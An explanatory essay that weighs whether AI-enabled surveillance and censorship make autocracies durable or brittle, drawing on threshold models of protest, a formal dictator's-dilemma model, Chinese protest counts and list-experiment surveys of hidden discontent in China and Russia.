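# How to tell whether AI makes autocracies durable or brittle: the observable evidence

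## What do the two camps expect, and where do their predictions part?

An autocracy is a country whose citizens cannot choose their rulers in fair, reasonably competitive elections. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that grades political systems, now counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, with 74% of people living under autocratic rule, according to WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026). The institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) puts that share at 50% in 2005.

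Many autocratic governments use AI to watch, sort and censor the people they rule, and writers on politics and technology disagree about the consequences. Some expect AI to make autocracies very hard to remove. Others expect it to keep these countries outwardly calm while their rulers lose track of what people think, until a shock brings the government down faster than anyone foresaw. The dispute is hard to settle because both camps expect to see much the same calm, heavily surveilled country in an ordinary year.

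### What would count as collapse

In *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz use "regime" for the basic rules, written or unwritten, by which a country chooses its leaders and policies. A regime lasts as long as the same group controls the government under the same rules, even if the individuals change. They code a regime as ended when an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office, when the ruling group changes the rules so much that leaders or major policies come from a different group, or when a coup, uprising, war or invasion installs a government with different rules. A coup that replaces one general with another from the same command council changes the leader but not the regime.

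Iran shows the difference between a change of leader, a change of regime and a transition to democracy. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, count two regimes there since 1925, with no democratic interlude: a monarchy that passed from father to son and fell in 1979, and the clerical regime that replaced it, which had outlived its first Supreme Leader by the time they wrote. Across all autocracies since the Second World War, only about 45% of leadership changes brought a change of regime, and fewer than a quarter brought democracy. They estimate that using leadership changes as a stand-in for regime failure understates the stability of autocracies by about 50%, while counting only transitions to democracy overstates regimes' survival by 100%.

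The two camps disagree about how AI affects the collapse hazard, the probability that a regime in power at the start of a year loses power during it. An AI autocracy is durable if its use of AI lowers that hazard, including under severe shocks. It is brittle if its use of AI keeps it calm in ordinary times but leaves it at least as likely to fail abruptly under a shock as it would be without AI. Both definitions compare the regime with the same regime without AI, which nobody can observe.

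### The tools at issue

The two camps in this debate focus on different AI tools. Face recognition matches a face on camera against stored photographs. Automated censorship uses a model to score posts and delete those it rates as sensitive. Risk scoring gives each person a number that estimates how likely they are to cause trouble. States already use all three. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) describes city-scale face-recognition grids, systems that remove posts in real time and predictive "pre-crime" dashboards.

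Mass reading of messages goes further, using a model to analyze a whole population's private conversations and to identify who thinks what. In automated enforcement, the system's output triggers a penalty without an official's decision. China's pandemic Health Code, which could stop a person from travelling when it turned red, was a mild case, and armed drones that act on a ruler's orders would be an extreme one.

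AI's role in all this is easy to overstate. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one part of a system that also includes biometric databases, internet filters, device tracking and payment systems, many of them older than recent machine learning. According to the paper, AI adds speed, scale and the ability to adapt.

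### Why AI might make autocracies durable

The earliest influential argument that AI makes autocracies durable is about information. *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018) treats democracy and dictatorship as rival systems for processing data. Twentieth-century dictatorships concentrated information and power in one place, where nobody could process the information fast enough. Harari considers this one reason the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States. Machine learning may reverse the handicap because it works better with more data. A state that pools everything about a billion people will train better algorithms than one that respects privacy and has only partial records on a million. Harari imagines a future North Korea that makes its citizens wear biometric bracelets and arrests anyone whose pulse shows anger at a picture of the leader. On this view, centralizing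 data helps a state understand its society better, and so make sounder decisions and earlier arrests.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, focuses instead on the people who carry out orders. Today's autocrats need them, and people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". Amodei argues that an autocracy that ran on AI would escape those limits. He worries about swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance that reads and makes sense of all electronic communication, propaganda that an AI agent tailors to a person over years, and better strategic advice than any human staff could give. Two of his claims bear directly on what we should expect to observe. He thinks AI could list the people who disagree with the government even when nothing they say or do makes this explicit. He also thinks AI persuasion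 could keep a population loyal under repression that would otherwise drive it to revolt. In his view, a balance of power between states would not help the people inside them, because they would have no powerful AI of their own.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could also help a dictator's regime last. Dictators now depend on supporters who administer the state and put down uprisings, and who can desert. If obedient AI did that work, those supporters would lose their leverage. Human loyalty also wavers over time, whereas a regime could store a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. They call the result value lock-in, in which a group entrenches its views and its regime might then last "an extremely long time".

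The automated army protects the dictator first, partly from his own party and generals. A ruler who used machines to replace both might be safer than any before him. Yet under the coding rules of Geddes and colleagues, he could well have ended one regime and begun another, because the group with a say in policy had changed. Statistics on collapse could then count the durable camp's central scenario as a breakdown.

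### Why AI might make autocracies brittle

The opposing argument rests mostly on two older ideas from political science. One is preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term for publicly stating a political view one does not privately hold, because the truth is risky. When enough people do this, a government that most of them dislike can look popular to both its officials and its subjects.

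The dictator's dilemma is the same difficulty from the ruler's side. Repression silences opponents, but it also keeps the ruler from learning about discontent. A ruler who wants to learn more has to let people speak, which also allows them to find one another.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that machine learning will worsen this trap, since models trained on doctored statistics and data from frightened citizens will reproduce the leader's own prejudices. In a later essay directed at Harari, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) expects that where many people are quietly angry, a small incident may set off general protest and even collapse, as in East Germany before the Berlin Wall fell and in Tunisia at the start of the Arab Spring. He called the bold arguments of the 2022 essay "plausibility claims"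 and put more trust in the work of the political scientist Eddie Yang, whose abstract is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Yang's testable proposition is that more repression leaves less information in the training data, which makes the AI perform worse.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that any system for predicting who is dangerous will make mistakes, wherever the state sets its cut-off. A low cut-off flags many harmless people, who come to resent being flagged, while a high one misses real threats. Genuine dissidents are so rare that even an accurate system will mostly flag the innocent. They expect governments to swing between the two settings, which they call "threshold whiplash". They also describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people censor themselves because they believe the state sees everything,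 but can quickly lose that belief once they see the system make mistakes in public.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI helps rulers by identifying known people in controlled settings, filtering content with predictable cues and sorting leads for human reviewers. They also accept that it may make repression cheaper and more precise in the short run. But they argue that better models will not remove the problem, because dissent will stay rare, citizens will keep changing their behaviour, and officials will keep adjusting the numbers they send upward.

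On that point they directly contradict Amodei. If a powerful model can infer from thousands of small traces the views a person is careful never to express, preference falsification will stop protecting dissidents and the ruler will learn what people think. The ruler will still not know if people get better at hiding their views as fast as models get better at inferring them. Either outcome seems possible, and today's face-recognition cameras are weak evidence of which to expect, since Amodei is writing about far more capable systems.

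A second, less discussed disagreement is whether a regime that misreads its society will fall. Surprise alone does not topple a regime. In Tunisia in 2011, as Geddes and colleagues recount, the dictator Zine Ben Ali fled after weeks of protest, and military and civilian elites who had supported his rule then cooperated to move the country toward democracy. The brittle camp's prediction depends on people like these, who can change sides. If Amodei and MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about loyal machines, a regime could misread its society badly and survive, so one could accept everything the brittle camp says about information and still expect the regime to last.

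The brittle camp's expectations about policy and personnel also draw on research that isn't about AI. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin model a dictator for whom repression reduces the immediate threat but makes losing power later more dangerous. So he values loyalty over competence, which makes wrong decisions more likely.

### The position in between

Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts, two leading experts on Chinese censorship, decline to join either camp. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex interviewed them about Amodei's essay in the spring of 2026. Pan said that no new technology favours governments or citizens in advance. People once greeted social media as a liberation technology, and it later served repression too. Roberts described a cat-and-mouse game in which people evade surveillance and governments respond with more of it. But she did think rulers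 gain by replacing human watchers, who may have motives of their own, with machines.

Pan and Roberts complicate the prediction that false alarms will make autocracies that use AI brittle. Pan argues that Chinese officials tolerate many false positives to avoid a single false negative, so wrongly flagging people does not by itself force the state to retreat. She thinks backlash depends on what share of the population is harmed. The zero-COVID lockdowns disrupted daily life for a large share of people, and protest followed. If face recognition cuts street crime for most people and ruins the lives of a few, there may be no backlash. Roberts infers that a more accurate system may provoke less resentment and so strengthen surveillance. Both say they do not know what the larger effects will be.

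Carrozza and colleagues, writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They argue that AI has given consolidated autocracies neither total control nor a new weakness, and they note that recorded dissent in China has kept rising under heavy surveillance. They see more danger in countries that are still becoming autocratic. China built its surveillance system over decades on top of neighbourhood committees and local police, but a government without that groundwork can now buy much of the equipment off the shelf. If they are right, an estimate of AI's average effect on "autocracies" would combine two quite different groups of countries.

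### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation helps to decide between two hypotheses only if one of them makes it more probable than the other does. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if the durable view is true) ÷ P(observation if the brittle view is true)

The odds we should give the durable view after seeing the evidence are the odds we gave it before, multiplied by this ratio. A ratio above 1 favours the durable view, a ratio below 1 favours the brittle view, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

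Calm streets may not help distinguish the two views. Suppose that a year without major protest has probability 0.9 under the durable view, because the state has deterred or persuaded its opponents, and also 0.9 under the brittle view, because angry people are hiding their anger. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so someone who began at three to one odds in favor of either view stays there after a calm year. Ten such years also leave the odds unchanged, since 1 multiplied by itself ten times is still 1.

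A nationwide protest that the security services failed to foresee would be evidence for the brittle view. If, to use invented numbers, the probability of such a protest over some period is 0.1 under the durable view and 0.3 under the brittle view, then the protest is three times as likely under the brittle view. A reader who gave the durable view a 50% chance before the protest should give it 25% afterward.

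The arithmetic is simple, but it takes discipline to fix the probabilities before looking at the evidence. Otherwise someone who expects brittleness can claim after every quiet decade that collapse is still coming, while someone who expects durability can blame every regime's fall on weak AI.

Several popular indicators don't help decide between the two camps. The most quoted is the number of closed-circuit cameras in China, which Truex puts at 400 million. But both camps expect a frightened autocrat to buy cameras, and Pan points out that China had them everywhere before large language models arrived. Security budgets are also ambiguous, because a government may spend more either because the tools work or because it needs staff to chase false alarms. The number of people it employs to handle each incident might be a better indicator, since those who think AI makes autocracies durable expect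 machines to replace these workers.

Approval polls in an autocracy do little to distinguish the two views, because approval comes out high whether people are content or afraid. A regime's survival over a few years is also very weak evidence. If AI cut the yearly risk of collapse to 2% under the durable view and left it at 4% under the brittle view, a regime would have a 90% chance of surviving five years under the durable view and an 82% chance under the brittle view. The ratio is about 1.1, so seeing a regime survive would raise a reader's confidence in the durable view from 50% to only 53%.

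### Where the predictions part

The table gives the direction of each view's predictions. Some entries are the writers' own forecasts, while others, especially those on purges, are inferences from the mechanisms they describe.

| Observation | Durable view | Brittle view |
|---|---|---|
| Protest size and spread | Small and local, even after a shock | Small in ordinary times, then sudden and nationwide |
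| Hidden discontent | Shrinks, or the state locates it | Grows, and the state does not see it |
| Collapse hazard | Lower in calm years and under shocks | Low in calm years, unchanged or higher under shocks |
| Policy errors | Fewer, with quicker correction | Larger, with late correction |
| Purges | Less frequent, aimed at real plots, with little loss of competence | More frequent, driven by suspicion, with loyalists replacing able officials |
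| Forecast accuracy in calm | High | High on paper |
| Forecast accuracy in crisis | Stays high | Drops sharply |
| Violence needed to survive a shock | Little, because the state stops organisers early | A great deal, because the state is taken by surprise |

The two camps disagree mostly about what happens under a shock. Severe shocks are rare, so the most informative observations are also the least frequent. That makes the predictions in the rows on hidden discontent and policy errors useful, since a researcher could in principle check them before a crisis.

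The last row needs care because heavy bloodshed can fit either view. Anastasopoulos and Lian hold that Iran's rulers survived the uprising of January 2026 through extreme violence, not technological control. Such violence fits the brittle view as long as humans do the shooting and might refuse. But a regime that put down a revolt with obedient drones would also have used great violence, and that would be the strongest confirmation the durable view could get. The record should therefore include who carried out the violence and whether any of them refused, along with the number of dead.

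The table also leaves out the possibility that AI makes little difference. A regime that is taken by surprise and survives by shooting people fits the brittle column better than the durable one, but it fits an ordinary twentieth-century dictatorship just as well. Pan notes that China was already detaining people preventively, by analogue methods, before generative AI. An observation can therefore count against the durable view without showing that AI made anything brittle. Showing that requires comparing regimes, or regions within one, that differ in little except their use of AI.

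## Does a fall in protests mean a lower risk of collapse?

From July to September 2026, the China Dissent Monitor, a database run by the American organisation Freedom House, counted 948 protests and other acts of dissent in China. That was 33% fewer than a year earlier, according to *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The fall could be a sign that surveillance and censorship work, which would support the view that AI makes autocracies durable. It could also mean only that people are more afraid, or that censors have become better at hiding protests from those who count them. Even a perfect count would leave the risk of collapse uncertain, because it would not include people who were close to joining the protests.

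### Why two equally quiet places can carry different risks

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, assumed that people decide whether to join a riot based partly on how many others have joined. Joining becomes safer as the crowd grows, since the police are less likely to catch any one person. A person's protest threshold is the number of people who must already be protesting before they join. Kuran (1989, 1991) applied the idea to revolutions and combined it with preference falsification. People who hide their views also hide their thresholds, so neither their neighbours nor their rulers know how close the country is to revolt.

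An example with ten people, adapted from one of Kuran's, shows how much can depend on a single person. In the "ready" village below, the villager with threshold 0 protests whatever the others do. The next two villagers each need to see two people protesting, so they stay at home. If the police then beat the brother of one of them and her threshold drops from 2 to 1, she joins the lone protester. Two protesters are enough to bring out the other villager with threshold 2, and three are enough for the villager with threshold 3. The chain continues until nine people are protesting. The villager with threshold 10 stays at home because the village has only nine other people.

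| Village | Thresholds | Protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Ready village | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| Ready village after one 2 becomes a 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |
| Reluctant village | 0, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 | 1 |
| Reluctant village after one 6 becomes a 1 | 0, 1, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 | 2 |

The reluctant village also starts with one protester. If a villager who needed to see six protesters before joining now needs to see only one, that villager joins, but nobody else does, because the next villager still needs to see six. The day before, a count of protests would have been the same in both villages.

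Knowing the average threshold wouldn't help much either. In the ready village it moved only from 4.7 to 4.6 while the crowd grew from one to nine. Macy and Evtushenko credit Granovetter with shifting attention from people's average interest in collective action to how that interest is distributed. Granovetter's equation makes the point for larger crowds. If r(t) is the share of people protesting at step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

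r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. Take 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, is 12, the equation settles at about four protesters. If it is 13, all hundred end up in the street.

A government with good surveillance could quieten the ready village in several ways, some of which would leave the government safer than others. The simplest is to arrest the villager with threshold 0. The number of protesters falls to zero, but the other nine villagers are as willing to protest as before, and if two strangers later march through the village, all nine will join in turn. After the beating, a better-informed government could stop the protest at three people by arresting only the villager with threshold 3. Officials would have to know thresholds that people take care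 to hide, which is roughly what Amodei expects powerful AI to infer. The government could also become durable in the full sense by frightening or persuading everyone until the ready village was as unwilling to protest as the reluctant one.

Censorship affects a different part of the model. People respond to the number of protesters they know about, and a censor can keep that number low. Freedom House's *Q&A* with Kevin Slaten, who leads research for the China Dissent Monitor, describes Chinese citizens who know that protests happen but may not know how common they are, even in their own cities. Suppose the villager whose threshold has dropped to 1 never hears of the lone protester. She stays at home, and so does everyone else. The censor has prevented a protest, and may go on doing so for years, but a single leaked video could still bring nine people into the street.

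### When ignorance endangers a ruler

In late 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu spoke to a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest, and the crowd jeered him. He was dead within four days. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses the scene to introduce a formal model of the dictator's dilemma, the problem that repression hides a ruler's unpopularity from him. The paper questions whether this always makes him less secure, since repression also hides his unpopularity from the opposition.

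In the model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular, and both start with the same estimate, p, of the chance that he is. They then see a public sign of his popularity, such as the behaviour of a crowd. A popular ruler always appears popular, while an unpopular one appears popular with probability q, which rises with repression because more people pretend to support him. The ruler decides whether to mobilise his security forces. The opposition sees his decision and then decides whether to challenge him, which reduces its payoff by k. He loses power only if he is unpopular, has not mobilised and faces a challenge. Mobilising is expensive, but less so in a more repressive state, which already has the forces on its payroll.

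If people openly show discontent, the ruler knows he is in trouble. He mobilises and survives. The dilemma arises when they show support, because the support may be fake. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is genuine is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

which falls as q rises. The ruler can now mobilise against a threat that may not exist, or save the expense and risk missing a real one.

The main proposition comes down to a comparison of three numbers, with the costs measured as shares of the value of holding power. A ruler who appears popular is in danger when

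cost of challenging < chance that he is in fact unpopular ≤ cost of mobilising

If the chance that the ruler is unpopular is too low to justify a challenge, the opposition stays at home. If it is high enough to justify mobilising, the ruler mobilises. In between, the opposition challenges him, betting that his support isn't real, while he bets that it is and doesn't mobilise. This middle range exists only for rulers whose popularity was doubtful enough to begin with.

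The table uses invented numbers, with a 40% initial chance that the ruler is popular and a cost of challenging of 30%.

| | Mild repression | Moderate repression | Heavy repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an unpopular ruler appears popular | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Cost of mobilising | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that discontent shows in public | 48% | 30% | 6% |
| Chance that a ruler who appears popular is in fact unpopular | 23% | 43% | 57% |
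| What happens when he appears popular | No mobilisation, no challenge | No mobilisation, challenge | Mobilisation, no challenge |
| Overall chance that he loses power | 0% | 30% | 0% |

Visible discontent falls from left to right, from 48% to 30% to 6%. The risk of losing power rises from zero to 30% and then drops back to zero. So a decline in visible discontent could mean that a regime's risk of losing power is rising or that it is falling.

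Gehlbach and colleagues do not discuss AI, but in their model it might have two separate effects. Surveillance that makes people more afraid raises the chance that an unpopular ruler will appear popular. Automated policing lowers the ruler's cost of mobilising. More fear alone could push the mildly repressive regime in the table into the danger zone. Cutting the cost of mobilising from 50% to 40% would be enough to take the moderately repressive regime out of it. If that cost fell below the opposition's cost of challenging, the danger zone would vanish.

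AI might also tell the ruler what people think while the opposition still had to guess. The paper does not cover that case, but its payoffs allow a rough estimate. An unpopular ruler who knew the truth would sometimes mobilise his troops and sometimes bluff by keeping them in barracks to look confident, and the opposition would sometimes challenge him anyway. With the numbers for moderate repression, the risk of collapse would fall from 30% to about 9%, which supports the view that AI makes autocracies durable.

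An older way for rulers to ease the dilemma is to hold a partly rigged election that they could still lose, so that the opposition takes a victory seriously. In the moderately repressive regime above, the best-designed election would cut the risk from 30% to about 13%. The working paper finds that a ruler who can hold such elections may choose more repression or less, depending on how easily he can build a repressive apparatus. The abstract of the published article, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), mentions only that manipulating information can allow for more repression.

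The zero in the last column depends on the strong assumption that security forces always obey and always win. If soldiers might refuse to shoot, a heavily repressive ruler who misjudges the public is still at risk. Replacing those soldiers with obedient machines would make the assumption more realistic.

### What the Chinese counts record

Slaten calls the China Dissent Monitor the only public database of protests in China. Its staff gather news reports, information from civil society groups and posts on Chinese social media, with help from a machine-learning tool built by Doublethink Lab, another non-governmental organisation. They concentrate on collective action in public places but include some online and less public dissent. Much of the work has to be done quickly because some posts disappear within minutes.

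Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* counts 3,704 events in 2024 and 5,343 in 2025, a rise of 44%. The *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) gives 846 events for the second quarter of 2026, 45% fewer than a year before. The count partly recovered to 948 in the third quarter, bringing the total since June 2022 to 16,845. That total grew by 77 more than the quarter's own events, presumably because staff also added older ones, so recent figures may still rise.

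Most of these protests concern money, housing or land. Workers led 44% of them in the third quarter, homeowners 27% and rural residents 9%. Protests over land seizures and forced relocation rose about fivefold between 2023 and 2025, even though the Chinese state already had plenty of surveillance cameras.

Freedom House thinks censorship is probably responsible for much of the 2026 drop in its count of protests, so it would be a mistake to treat the drop as a fall in protest itself. On 12 February the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, began a campaign telling platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House's preliminary estimate is that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, were down by half from March to June compared with the year before the campaign.

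The size of the correction can determine whether protests rose or fell. The recorded number of protests is the actual number multiplied by the share that the database catches. If censorship halved that share, a 45% fall in the record would mean that actual protests had risen by 10%, since 0.55 ÷ 0.5 = 1.1. If it cut the share by only a quarter, actual protests would have fallen by about 27%. Nobody outside the Chinese state knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the state may not know either.

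The halving of Douyin posts could reflect either censorship or fewer protests. In the first quarter of 2024, during an earlier censorship campaign, Freedom House found fewer protest posts on Douyin but recorded 21% more protests than a year earlier. The timing of the 2026 drop points to censorship, so the drop is weak evidence of how many people protested in the street.

### How better censorship distorts the data

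Researchers compile protest data in two main ways. In machine-coded databases, such as GDELT, software scans news reports and extracts who did what, where and when. In hand-coded databases, people read the reports and decide what counts as a protest. The China Dissent Monitor uses software to find material but relies heavily on human staff.

Machine coding applies the same rules to large amounts of text, but its counts depend on how much journalists write. If forty outlets cover one march, poorly matched reports can be counted as several marches, while a strike that no outlet covers is not counted at all. Software trained on last year's posts may also miss the new euphemisms people adopt when censors delete the obvious words. Human coders understand slang better and can recognise when two videos show the same street, but they are slow, and the number of events they find depends on how many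 coders there are. The China Dissent Monitor stopped operating for part of 2025 after cuts to American foreign funding, and a gap like that in the data can look much like the result of a successful crackdown.

Neither method can detect an event that leaves no trace, so better censorship lowers both kinds of count even if people protest as much as before. This seriously complicates estimates of AI's effect on unrest, because AI may prevent some protests and hide others, and both effects lower the recorded number.

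Censorship also changes which protests remain visible. Freedom House checked 2,970 Douyin posts about protests from the second half of 2025 and found that two-thirds had disappeared. Censorship was heaviest for posts about petitioners or injured people and their families, about protests in Beijing or Xinjiang, and about officials detaining or beating protesters. Ethnic and religious minorities and activists rarely appear on Chinese social media in the first place, because the state watches them more closely. The remaining posts therefore overrepresent wage and housing disputes, and this bias will grow as censorship improves.

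Censorship could make protests look larger or smaller on average than they are. Suppose each post has a 50% chance of lasting long enough for someone to record it. A small protest with one post then has a 50% chance of entering the database, and a large one with ten posts is almost certain to. If censors cut each post's chance to 25%, the database loses half of the small protests it used to catch but still includes 94% of the large ones. Protests would seem to have become rarer and bigger, which is what people who think AI makes autocracies brittle expect. In practice, censors target topics that are spreading, so the largest protests might be the ones missing from the database.

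If two sources work independently, researchers can use the overlap between them to estimate how many protests both missed. Suppose a labour group lists 200 protests, a social media team finds 300, and 60 are on both lists. The team found 30% of the labour group's protests, so if it found 30% of all protests, there were about 1,000. But a protest that censors hide from one source is often hard for the other to find too, which makes the estimate too low. Researchers could also track how quickly posts disappear and adjust the count when deletion speeds up.

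The people who keep such lists are at risk. The citizen journalist Xiao Wu went missing in September 2026, and Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) cites reports that police in Guangzhou have detained him. Informed sources link this to his work on a review of labour rights incidents in 2025.

Protest counts also miss some forms of discontent. "Lying flat", a popular Chinese term for refusing to strive, worries the Communist Party enough that the Ministry of State Security blamed it on foreign forces this year, as Slaten describes in Freedom House's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens* (2026). It is hard to say whether people who have given up striving would join a revolt. Surveys designed to draw out concealed opinions might help.

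### What to watch besides the number of protests

Both camps expect fewer small protests, but only the durable camp expects fewer large ones too. In the threshold model, this would happen because the state stops protests before they spread or raises everyone's threshold for joining. A useful measure is therefore the share of protests that reach several hundred or several thousand people. Since 2024, Freedom House has recorded at least 30 protests in which hundreds of people turned out over harm to a person or, in one case, to animals. These are a tiny part of the more than 10,000 events it recorded over that time, and we would need similar figures for earlier years to show a trend.

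In two of these cases, repression that officials presumably meant as a deterrent lowered some people's thresholds for joining a protest. In August 2025, residents of Jiangyou, in Sichuan, protested against officials' weak response to the violent bullying of a teenage girl. Police cracked down on several hundred people outside the government building, and by that evening thousands were in the streets. In Chongqing in June 2026, small actions against a man accused of torturing cats and dogs grew into a protest that lasted four days. Police detained some participants on the first day, and more people came out in defiance.

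Spread between cities is a greater danger to a regime than rapid growth within one. The durable camp expects censors and police to keep a protest where it began. The brittle camp expects them to fail occasionally, after which people in distant cities take up the same cause within days, as they did in China in November 2022. A researcher could measure this by recording how long the same demand takes to appear in a second, fifth and tenth city. Protests over separate grievances would not count. For example, on the evening the Chongqing protest began, hundreds of people marched on a government office 300 kilometres away, but they did so because a boy had drowned. Freedom House reports no spread to other cities from either Chongqing or Jiangyou. In both cases the local authorities look clumsy, but the state as a whole still looks able to contain a protest.

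Protesters' demands matter because a regime can pay workers the wages they are owed but has little to offer people who want a different government. If AI makes autocracies durable, protesters should keep blaming employers, property managers and local officials, whereas if it makes them brittle, the same grievances should suddenly turn against the national leadership. In Jiangyou some protesters chanted "give us back democracy", and Freedom House says that in both cases discussion moved quickly from the original grievance to wider discontent with the government. Yet in the second quarter of 2026, disputes with property-management companies, mostly over fees and shared funds, accounted for 55% of homeowner protests. This indicator is especially vulnerable to censorship, so a lack of political slogans in the data is weaker evidence than their presence.

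The most informative comparison may be how people respond to similar shocks over time. Chinese workers protest over unpaid wages before every Lunar New Year, so researchers can compare their response from year to year. In the four months before the 2026 holiday, Freedom House counted 60% more of these protests than a year earlier. It attributes the rise to a slowing economy and more firms unable to pay, so the shock had grown too. To account for this, researchers would need to divide the number of protests by the number of workers owed money. If that ratio fell as local governments adopted more AI, and large protests did not become more common, those who think AI makes autocracies durable would have a good case. Those who think AI makes autocracies brittle also expect the ratio to fall, but only until a severe shock.

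Gehlbach and colleagues' model gives a reason to also record how often the state deploys police against protests that never happen. In the model, a ruler who cannot tell real support from fake, but can mobilise police cheaply, will do so often and sometimes unnecessarily. Frequent deployments without protests would therefore suggest that he still cannot tell how much of his support is real. They would not mean that he is about to fall, because in the model he stays in power by mobilising whenever he is in doubt. He becomes more vulnerable if his police become expensive or unreliable before he has learned what people think.

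## Can discontent be measured while people are afraid to voice it?

The brittle camp predicts that as surveillance grows, the gap between what people think of their government and what they say about it will widen. The durable camp expects the gap to shrink because the state wins people over, or to stop mattering because critics who can't find one another can't act together. To test either prediction, researchers have to estimate support for a regime among people who have good reason to lie about their views.

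*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) argues that people give false answers only when four conditions hold: they have somebody in mind, such as the police; they think the police could learn their answer; they know which answer the police would prefer; and they expect to suffer for giving a different one. Surveillance strengthens the belief that the police could learn the answer. The usual remedy is to ask a question whose answer would be of no use to the police.

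### Hiding an answer in a count

In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide people into two groups and ask how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Suppose 1,000 people see three harmless statements, about football, tea and city life, and agree with 1.4 of them on average. Another 1,000 see the same three plus "I support the president", and agree with 2.1 on average. Because the groups are random, they should agree with the harmless statements about equally. The extra 0.7 must come from the statement about the president, so about 70% of people support him. If 90% claim to support him when asked directly, that is 20 points higher than the list estimate.

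Researchers can't tell whether someone in the second group who answers "two" accepts the sensitive statement, but they can tell if the answer is "zero" or "four". They therefore pick harmless statements so that few people will accept all of them or reject all of them.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise, because half the sample never sees the sensitive statement and the harmless ones add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. With 1,000 people, a gap would have to be larger than about 16 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

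Both camps make predictions about changes in the gap, which are even harder to detect than the gap itself. On the same assumptions, two surveys of 2,000 people each, taken some years apart, would reliably detect a change only if it was about 17 points or more. Detecting a change of 5 points would require more than 20,000 people in each survey, and most of the surveys below had between 1,600 and 2,000.

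### A Chinese trend that may not be one

People seem to exaggerate their support for authoritarian regimes. Across 21 list experiments, the average exaggeration was 14.2 points, according to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. The results vary so much that a new study would have only an even chance of finding a figure between 4.5 and 23.9.

*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) surveyed 1,602 Chinese internet users in spring 2018. Asked directly, 90.4% said they trusted the central government, while the list experiment put the figure at 76.7%. For local government the figures were 72.3% and 67%, although the margin of error on the 67% included 50%. The largest gap concerned the removal, weeks earlier, of the limit on the president's terms. Of those who took a side when asked directly, 59.6% said they supported it, but the list estimate for the same people was 22.6 points lower.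 People may therefore hide their views on a particular decision much more than their views on the government in general.

Researchers ran two online surveys about Communist Party rule in China, in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people. In June, 94% said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, but list experiments, which conceal each person's answer, put his support at between 65% and 70%. Just over half agreed in a list experiment that China's system of government was best. When asked directly, only 8% of those unwilling to protest gave fear as the reason. The list experiment suggested that fear kept nearly 40% of all respondents from protesting.

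Trust in China may have declined somewhat, as Nicholson and Huang think, but the survey results can't establish it. The reported gap widens over time, which looks like what the brittle camp predicts. It was 4 points in a face-to-face survey in 2012–13, 14 in Nicholson and Huang's 2018 results, and nearly 30 in the 2020 surveys on Xi's leadership. Chinese surveillance expanded over the same years. But Nicholson and Huang also cite two online surveys, published in 2018 and 2019, with gaps of 28 and 25 points. Estimates from roughly the same period therefore differ by as much as 14 points, more than half of the apparent rise. The surveys also asked different questions of different kinds of people, who may answer differently when typing alone than when facing an interviewer.

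### Fidel Castro as a control

Russia has the better series, because the same team repeated the survey with much the same lists. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) uses surveys by the Levada Center, a respected Russian pollster, which interviewed about 1,600 people face to face in each round. In January 2015, people shown a list of three other politicians said they supported 1.11 of them on average, while people shown the same three plus Vladimir Putin said they supported 1.92. The difference implies that 81% supported Putin, with a 95% confidence interval from 70% to 91%. When asked directly, 86% said they supported him, so there was little sign that people were lying.

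By 2020–21 the results had apparently changed. Between 63% and 69% of Russians said they supported Putin, while the list experiments put his support at between 40% and 54%. On their own, these figures would suggest that much of his support was fake.

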